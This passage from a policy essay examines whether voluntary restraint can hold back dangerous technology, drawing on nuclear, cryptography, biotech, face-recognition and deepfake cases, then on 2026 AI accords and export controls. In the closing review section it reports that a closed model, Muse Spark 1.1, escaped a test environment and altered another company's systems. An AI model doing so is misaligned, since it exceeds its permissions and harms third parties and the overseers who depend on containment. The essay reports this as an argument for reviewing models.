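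Almost none of the five conditions held. Joliot-Curie heard nothing for weeks after Szilard's first letter, he stood to lose credit for a major discovery, and the Americans could not punish him for publishing. He also had no reason to be sure every other laboratory would stay silent.

The second attempt worked much better. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested that this could help Germany. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on uranium before publication. The scheme was voluntary, but anyone who wanted to publish in an American journal had to go through an editor who supported it. Editors also recorded when they received each withheld paper. When the *Physical Review* printed papers on plutonium in 1946, it included those dates, so their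 authors kept priority despite the delay. Scientists therefore lost less by waiting, which is what Askell and colleagues call low exposure.

The war had a larger effect than the editors did. After the war began, France's scientists stopped publishing on fission, the main American researchers increasingly worked for the government, and everyone could see whom a publication might help. It is therefore hard to say how well Breit's committee would have worked in peacetime. The lack of papers was also a clue to the secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American and British physicists no longer published on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

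### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

By the late 1970s, university researchers were inventing codes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government, feared it could not break. In 1981 a group set up by the American Council on Education recommended a compromise in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication and the agency could ask for changes, but authors would remain free to refuse.

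One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, rejected the plan in a dissenting report. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for a coding device, then lifted it after public protest. He argued that even voluntary limits would discourage research that businesses and ordinary citizens needed to protect their own information. Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, while others published without doing so.

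The pressure not to publish affected some people more than others. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed such secrecy and had no government contracts to lose, and he posted it to an internet discussion group. After that, Merkle and Xerox could no longer decide whether the paper became public.

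The scheme could delay a paper but not keep strong cryptography from the public, because researchers had published some of the most important methods before it started and foreign authors did not have to take part.

AI companies did something similar with individual discoveries in 2026. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that several companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. An official declined to name the companies, and the details remained private, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

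These companies had good reasons to keep quiet. Private disclosure gives organisations time to replace weak encryption, and a company earns more goodwill by reporting a flaw than by publishing how to exploit it. But their restraint covers only a few discoveries, and it does not stop others from making them with another model. The official warning may even encourage people to look for flaws, as the silence about fission encouraged Flerov.

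### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists came closer to full compliance. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

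Many laboratories could have broken the pause, but none is known to have done so. Several people who signed the letter led the field and had postponed their own experiments, so other researchers could see that the request was sincere. The pause covered only some experiments and had a clear endpoint, and few companies yet had money at stake. A scientist who waited would lose a few months, while one who went ahead would offend the people who reviewed grants and papers.

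The later rules had more force because they were tied to funding. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with modified genes without his university's approval. He lost several grants and had to give up a senior post.

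The pause did not test what would happen if a capable laboratory thought the whole restriction was mistaken and planned to ignore it. The Asilomar conference also lifted most of the restrictions, so scientists never had to give up the technology itself. As a model for AI, the episode supports a short pause with a definite purpose much better than a permanent refusal to publish.

### Face recognition

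In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a system that could identify people from photographs and had decided not to release it. Facebook later built similar tools and kept them for internal use. Both companies had the photographs, money and engineers to let anyone with a phone identify strangers. They also had famous brands and many other products that a scandal could damage.

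Clearview AI, a small New York company founded in 2017, copied pictures from social networks and other websites, used published research to build face-matching software, and sold searches to the police. When the *New York Times* revealed its work in January 2020, Clearview had more than three billion images, and over 600 law enforcement agencies had used it in the previous year. Google, Facebook and other companies told it to stop copying their images, but it continued.

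Clearview also had a better market because larger companies held back. In June 2020, IBM left the general face-recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its system, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law existed, but Clearview kept selling. Askell and colleagues had used face recognition to explain why companies might ask for regulation. A company that pays for safeguards may not recover the cost if its competitors face neither liability nor rules. Microsoft had called for regulation in 2018 partly for this reason.

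The larger companies' restraint may have delayed a widely used service by several years, although Clearview's product also became easier to build as algorithms improved and more photographs went online. The restraint did not prevent the tool from appearing. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States, but by then anyone could search for a face on another site, PimEyes.

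### YOLO after Joseph Redmon left

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program that finds and labels objects in images and video, and published its code. In February 2020 he said he had stopped working on computer vision because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy.

Alexey Bochkovskiy, who already maintained a popular version of Redmon's code, published YOLOv4 with two colleagues in April 2020, and the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June. Redmon's withdrawal added no visible delay. His successors broke no agreement, because he had not tried to organise one, and they gained users and reputation by continuing. Once working code has been published, a developer who withdraws from the field stops only their own future contributions.

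### What separated the cases that held

| Case | Who could defect | Who did | What a defector risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Joliot-Curie's team | Almost nothing | Weeks of delay at most |
| Fission, from 1940 | Authors writing for American journals | Few or none openly | Refusal by editors and wartime disapproval | Important papers stayed unpublished until 1946 |
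| Cryptography, from 1981 | Any researcher | Davida and others who refused review, then Gilmore | Little, unless they depended on the government | Some papers delayed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | None known | Standing and future grants | The pause held until scientists agreed on rules |
| Face recognition, from 2011 | Companies with enough photographs | Clearview and PimEyes | Little before the lawsuits | Possible delay of several years, then widespread use |
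| YOLO, 2020 | Anyone able to improve the public code | Several groups | Nothing | No visible delay |

The agreements that held involved editors or funders whom almost everyone capable of defecting needed. Participants also agreed only to wait, and at the end they would get credit for their work or permission to resume it. The number of possible defectors does not explain the results well. Szilard had few laboratories to persuade and failed, while many laboratories observed the pause on recombinant DNA.

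The cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember the famous ones. A successful agreement among a handful of researchers might leave no public record. But the pattern fits the five conditions, and it is unfavourable to restraint over AI models. A company such as Z.ai can pay for its own research, publish on its own page and gain customers by doing so.

### What machine-learning researchers support

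Professional pressure works only if members of the profession agree on what to punish. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2.

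The survey asked whether research institutions, including companies and universities, should practise "pre-publication review". The researchers defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. Fifty-nine per cent agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Someone could support such discussions and still publish every paper, so this is not evidence that 59% would let a committee stop them from publishing.

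Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, and 84% said researchers must share a general description of their methods every time. Only 22% said the same of the trained model. The profession is therefore more open to researchers withholding weights than withholding methods.

Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had less influential publication records. Few respondents did research in China, which now produces some of the strongest open-weight models. The survey is seven years old. A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023 found that about 70% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, close to the 68% in 2019. However, the 2023 survey was mainly about forecasts.

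Survey answers about military work suggest how far some researchers would go to enforce a norm. If their organisation decided to work on weapons that kill without human control, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Few people face that choice, and respondents risk nothing by saying they would act. But 58% strongly opposed such work, a much clearer consensus than the field has ever shown against publishing models.

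Researchers also trusted some possible referees more than others. On a scale from 0 to 3, scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Chinese technology companies scored below every American one listed except Facebook. Respondents who had studied in China trusted Chinese companies more than respondents who had studied in the United States did. A review run by American companies might therefore have little authority with the developers who most needed persuading.

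### Review by conferences

Conferences have already tried a limited form of ethics review. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to describe the wider effects of their work and asked ethics advisers to look at papers that raised concerns. It rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. Another large conference, ICLR, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

Rejecting so few papers could still influence many authors, since some may have changed or abandoned a project to avoid trouble. But authors often post a paper online before a conference decides whether to accept it, so rejection denies them prestige without stopping others from reading the work.

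The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a more systematic method after two workshops held with the Partnership on AI. Reviewers would list a paper's risks, weight each by severity, and multiply the weight by a likelihood score from 0 to 5. If the reviewers' average total exceeded a fixed limit, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts, or set stricter conditions for publication. For example, if helping cyberattacks had a hypothetical weight of 10 and a likelihood of 3, that risk would add 30 points.

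Averaging the scores prevents the most optimistic person from deciding for everyone. But it can hide a danger that only one specialist has noticed, and the reviewers would first have to agree on the weights, which may be the very thing they dispute. The institute also recommended a public list of rejected papers, with reasons, to expose unfair decisions, but listing papers rejected as dangerous would show people what to look for.

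The Partnership on AI published recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, and leaders of research groups to consider harms earlier and praise people who identify them. It asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and create a separate process for high-risk papers. Praise rewards caution, but the recommendations include no penalty for organisations that ignore them. They also focus on research papers, while companies in 2026 often release a model with a web page and a download.

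### Whether strict norms drive work underground

Strict review might push dangerous research out of sight. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes this fear as a "black market" for research, in which rejected authors share their work through other channels and miss the criticism that might have made it safer.

The institute thinks this is unlikely to happen on a scale that would justify weaker standards. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need recognised publications to advance. Acceptance by a respected journal also makes people trust and repeat a claim, and rejected papers receive less attention.

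This reply is persuasive about people who want academic careers, but it does not cover developers who earn money from the tool or believe the restriction is wrong. Gilmore wanted Merkle's paper to be public because the NSA had tried to suppress it. Clearview kept its work quiet at first, but to avoid public attention rather than academic review. Most dissenting AI developers have no need to hide and can publish under their company's name. They lose some independent scrutiny by skipping peer review, although anyone can test the weights they publish.

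### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the accord sets no consequences for companies that break it.

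Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. The company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as computer security, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

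None of the four layers concerns whether a company should publish weights, code or methods. A strict reading might make it difficult to release open weights, because a developer cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. But Meta and Nvidia had both signed the July letter defending open-weight models, so they presumably do not read the accord that way. Anthropic had refused to sign that letter. The accord left out the question that had divided the companies in July, which may be partly why they could agree in September.

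Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, nor did any Chinese developer. The text holds "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it appears to be written on behalf of everyone who trains or deploys frontier models. The accord gives signatories no way to act against a company that disagrees.

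The five conditions explain why signing was easy. AP points out that the companies already do, or had already promised to do, some of what the accord calls for, so a signatory gives up little even if the others break their word. Signing may earn customers' trust and delay stricter laws, though the text acknowledges that legislation may make sense later. A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps future regulation, but no fine.

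Auditors could help most with trust, because companies would no longer have to take each other's word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two favourable reports may mean different things. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by MercoPress, objected that the companies can define safety for themselves.

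The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. These dates make a company's inaction easier to notice and give the public a specific failure to criticize.

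The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could eventually produce a common rule on release, but Crowell & Moring warn that they may raise problems under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. People have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A joint promise to withhold models, backed by a boycott of anyone who released one, would probably invite a stronger challenge. The companies would need the government's help to penalise dissenters without that legal risk, as the nuclear industry had with INPO. Even then, an American regulator could not inspect Z.ai. Z.ai could also have signed the accord and released GLM-5.3 without breaking any of its terms.

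## Removing tools that most developers condemn: sexual deepfake software

Hardly any developer defends software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, so restraint should be easier to achieve here than for language models or hacking tools. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied eight websites that host image-generating models. Seven of the sites publish rules, and all seven prohibit or restrict models that imitate real people. The eighth is an archive founded to preserve access to models that other hosts remove.

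*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites reports since 2023 of students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries making sexual images of their classmates.

### From the general model to the user

Most sexual deepfake images start with a general image or video model that its developer meant for ordinary uses. Some developers publish the weights, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in 2022, and anyone can then fine-tune them. Fine-tuning often produces a small add-on file that lets the general model reproduce a single face or style, and people share these files on hosting sites. Many users instead upload a photograph to an app or website and pay for the result, without handling a model themselves.

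| Link in the chain | Who can refuse | What a refusal leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| General image or video model | Its developer, before publication | Weights already published |
| Altered model | The person who makes it | Everyone else able to make one |
| Site that hosts models or code | The site's owner | Copies on other sites and users' computers |
| App or website that makes the images | Its operator, app stores, search engines and advertisers | Rival apps, and people who run models themselves |
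| Payment | Card companies and payment processors | Free tools and cryptocurrency |
| Site where people share the images | Its owner and the companies that keep it online | Other forums and private chat groups |

The developer of the general model can make misuse harder but cannot rule it out. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a collection of 24,105 sexual deepfakes that users posted on an anonymous forum between January and March 2026. A commercial detection tool attributed two-thirds of the videos to one open-weight video model. The model's developer reports filtering all inappropriate material out of the training data, but other people have since fine-tuned the model to produce such material.

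### DeepNude's withdrawal in 2019

DeepNude was a $50 program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its makers, who gave their location as Estonia, had offered it for several months before the news site Motherboard wrote about it in June 2019. They said they had "greatly underestimated" demand (*'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor*, 2019). They withdrew the program on 27 June, explaining that the probability of misuse was "too high" and that they did not want to make money this way (BBC News, *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*).

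DeepNude's creators also expected the withdrawal to be incomplete, writing, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," according to Thalen in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*. Poynter (2019) reports that the code had already spread online by the time they announced the withdrawal. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, began removing copies under its community guidelines, but others kept circulating.

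The withdrawal ended the original makers' sales but did not delay the tool's spread, because copies were already available. Publicity may also have increased demand. Medeiros and colleagues cite research that found large increases in activity on technical forums after news coverage of tools such as DeepNude.

### Civitai's restrictions in 2025

Civitai is a website where people share modified versions of image-generating models. Before the site banned models of real people, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models there with the tag "Celebrity", nearly all of which imitated real people. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400. In a closer study of 2,083 such models from Civitai and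 a second host, 96% imitated women.

Nobody knows how many of these models people used for sexual images. Civitai already banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could produce them, so uploaders had a reason to leave sexual uses out of their descriptions. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw".

The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, but a few accounts supplied many of them, including one that had uploaded 975. Banning the most active accounts would therefore have removed many models, though almost half the accounts had uploaded only one.

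Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people in May. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) attributes the ban to new regulation and pressure from payment processors. Journalists had linked the site to sexual deepfakes since 2023, so legal and financial pressure seems to have worked where bad publicity had not. But payment companies have limited power. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency when mainstream processors withdrew.

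Users then organised to save the banned models. They archived more than 5,000 and uploaded them to another large host, according to Kamachee and colleagues. This is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The rest may have become harder to find, although other people could have kept uncounted copies.

Wang and colleagues found that much of the copying happened even earlier. Civitai announced its first set of stricter rules on 23 April, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on the archive that publishes no rules. This batch made up almost half of all the harmful models dated April 2025 on the eight sites. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers put their models. But since so many arrived on one day, the archive could also have copied them in bulk, without their makers' involvement.

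Across all eight sites, Wang and colleagues identified 23,947 models advertised for harmful uses, and about 12% remained available after the original host had banned them. Only 935 of the 23,947 imitated real people. Most of the others made other kinds of sexual images or copied protected characters. The effect of Civitai's ban can't be judged by comparing the 935 with the earlier count of 34,439, because the two studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for about ten words in each category of harm and kept only models that openly advertised a harmful use.

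The evidence on models that people share to make sexual deepfakes is less encouraging. Cui and colleagues followed links from the anonymous forum and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, including 864 that imitated particular people. Nearly all of the 1,451 came through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

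The archive's central role might also make it vulnerable. It stores many of its files on a mainstream host, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to only 424 accounts, which the host could close. However, four-fifths of the collections containing the files had missing or blank descriptions, so a moderator searching descriptions for suspicious words would miss them.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

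MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes and arranging for others to make them. Reddit's ban on its main deepfake forum in 2018 led to the site's creation a week later. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes sharing such images a federal crime. Nobody has confirmed that the law caused the closure.

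Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether activity moved to three other forums. For each forum's deepfake section, they combined the forum's other pornographic sections into a mixture whose weekly activity had closely matched the deepfake section's before the House vote. They used the mixture to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections and ranked the results. The table gives the average differences between actual and estimated activity over the 23 weeks after the vote.

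| Section | Difference in posts per week | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, first forum | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| AI-generated images, second forum | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| "Fakes", second forum | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| "Celebrities", second forum | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Requests, anonymous forum | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The increases are large compared with the activity on MrDeepfakes, which had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or well under 200 a week. The first forum also gained about 111 more newly active contributors each week than the mixture predicted. The closure clearly did not reduce activity on these three sites.

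It is less clear how much of the increase the closure caused. On the first forum, activity began to rise in mid-March, before either event and around the time a British deadline for online platforms took effect. The anonymous forum was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its trend harder to interpret. Ranking first among only ten sections is also weak evidence. Finally, the study counted posts rather than readers, so it would miss anyone who used to visit MrDeepfakes and stopped looking after it closed.

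### Laws against the images and the tools

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone online without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, sites that carry users' posts have also had to let victims request removal. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

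The Act covers only the person who posts an image and the site that carries it. Medeiros and colleagues note that it does not reach people who build the tools, teach others to use them, advertise apps or request images. Users of the forum they studied knew this, and some said they shared material in private encrypted groups because they believed the law did not cover them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three forums they studied was removing images, but their data end in September 2025, before the removal duty began.

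Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal material. Platforms had to complete their first assessments by 16 March 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, has since sent formal information notices to two of the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2025, British law covered sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and the government had said it intended to criminalise making them too. Medeiros and colleagues write that British law in 2026 does criminalise making them, but think it still does not deter people who distribute the tools.

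The European Union has gone further by banning the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell, supply or use an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The ban also covers services that lack sufficient protection against this misuse, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

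A general image model can therefore remain legal. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology. A company that hosts a model can meet this standard by blocking certain requests, which a developer that has published the weights cannot do.

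The law protects only identifiable people. In the same article, the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz says she fears that requiring victims to prove they are identifiable will make the protection harder to use.

On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps. It chose companies that can cut off access to many apps at once. App stores are often the main way people reach the apps, according to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

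Enforcement has otherwise started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. This gives a baseline for later comparisons, but one day is too soon to judge the law. A more lasting problem is that 15 months after the deadline for appointing the regulators who must enforce it, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not done so, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. Regulators will also struggle to reach services hosted outside the EU.

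### Prevention, delay and the number of users

None of these removals prevented people from obtaining the tools. One archive kept models available after seven other hosts had adopted rules against them, just as one dissenting developer can undo the restraint of many. There is also no evidence that the removals caused much delay. Restrictions that begin after a tool is public can interrupt access but can't postpone its first release. DeepNude's code spread before its makers withdrew it, and users copied many of Civitai's models before the ban on real people took effect.

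Removal may have reduced the number of users, though this is harder to measure. After Civitai's ban, one forum user complained that they had to make new models privately and couldn't find any for two particular celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of models and other resources on the forum rose briefly in July and August 2025, perhaps because people were looking for replacements.

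Many people who want these images cannot make them and must ask others. Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 requests for images on the forum between June and November 2025, and only 62 received a reply with an image. Their software probably missed some replies, but even a large undercount would leave most requests unmet. Some users learn to make the images themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously talked to someone who taught others or shared tools. The people who taught or shared tools wrote only 1.3% of the posts, so removing their guides might limit the number of new makers more than deleting individual images would.

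Apps remove the need for this skill, so they can reach far more people. Entrevue reports hundreds of millions of downloads worldwide for pornographic deepfake apps. But an app has an operator who can change how it works, and many apps depend on users to advertise them. On a mainstream discussion site, two-thirds of the users who mentioned one of these apps also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. In October 2025, the operator of the most mentioned app changed its terms to allow these rewards to be cancelled. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, although some users moved to other apps.

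The largest burst of images came from xAI's chatbot Grok. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that its users generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than 270,000 a day, compared with about 590 a day in the collection from the anonymous forum. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a sexualised image need not be explicit. But they suggest that a mainstream hosted service can add far more users than an obscure archive, and its owner can restrict it for everyone at once. X, the social network that offers Grok, announced new limits on the chatbot's image tool after the public outcry.

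Deleting models of celebrities does little for most other victims. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the deepfakes they collected showed people who were not celebrities, compared with less than 5% in earlier studies. Part of the difference comes from where researchers looked, because MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets, but the technology has also changed. Making a model of one person used to require a set of photographs, which made celebrities easier targets, while newer tools can work from a single picture. For a student whose classmate has her photograph, whether app stores remove apps that use these tools matters more than whether Civitai hosts a model of a film star.

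## What the law can do to a developer who disagrees

The European Union could ban software that undresses people in photographs because almost nobody defends it. A developer that publishes a powerful general model has customers, lawyers and sometimes a government on its side. A law can stop such a developer only if three conditions are met. First, the government needs authority over the developer, which usually means the company has staff, property or customers in that government's territory. Second, the law has to cover release itself, because a rule about sales or exports may not apply to a file that anyone can download for free. Third, the penalty, or a court order backed by one, has to come before copies spread.

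Governments often have time to act before a model's weights are released, even though copies spread quickly afterward. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about ten days before it planned to publish the weights, and Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3. The United States had little authority over either company, but China had plenty. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not consider the release of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

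A government can restrict a company even after it moves abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese regulators reviewed the purchase and had it reversed.

### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s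 Fable 5. Here’s why*.

The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company's staff had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic objected to the procedure but did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

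The order took two of the world's best models away from every customer almost at once, which no professional norm could have done. This was possible because Anthropic was an American company that hosted its models. Publishers of open weights faced no such order and took advantage of it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, add that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free of "the risk of export controls".

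### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export rules define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which somebody in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. A person who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights or code. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service outside the export rules, which supports the view that hosted access isn't an export.

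The opposite view is that an answer can itself contain controlled technology. If a model writes a working attack for a user abroad, something of military value has left the country even though the weights have not. But this argument better justifies controlling particular answers than controlling every conversation with the model.

According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government's order to Anthropic was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The article advised companies to check more than direct logins, because an internal tool or an automated agent might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Anthropic obeyed the order and the government lifted it within three weeks, which left the legal question open.

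### Why American export rules leave open weights alone

The export rules generally exclude published information and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. This exclusion protects textbooks, conference papers and most free software. A developer can therefore exempt its weights from export licensing by publishing them, but may need a licence to share the same file with only one foreign partner.

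The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it wrote the first American export control on model weights in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion left most open development outside the controls. Officials thought at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

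The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model. This was sensible, since restricting a model is pointless once a better one is public. But it meant that one dissenting developer could reduce everyone else's obligations by publishing a more capable model. Suppose the best open-weight model scored 50 on some measure of ability. The government could then control a closed model that scored 60, but the control would lapse if another developer published the weights of a model that scored 61.

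The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply. Since then, the United States has had no general export control on model weights, open or closed.

### The August 2026 review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, in which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The National Security Agency and other agencies would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

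Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and described it to companies at a private meeting on 4 August. Unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* said officials had stated that open-weight models would be exempt, including Chinese companies' models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering models made by American companies.

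No official text confirms any of these accounts. A White House official told reporters that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and Hess reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, praised open-source AI in a speech that week, which is consistent with an exemption but doesn't establish one. The exemption is likely but unconfirmed, and its exact terms are unknown.

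MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks exempting open-weight models is a mistake. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported framework, version 1.1 would qualify for review because it is closed, although Meta could still switch it off. Version 1.2 would be exempt, even though Meta could never recall it once the weights were published.

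Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and measure what the model does without them. This is a reply to a common defence of the exemption, that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. That reply is weaker because the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and stop some of them.

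### Whether the rules bind mainly the willing

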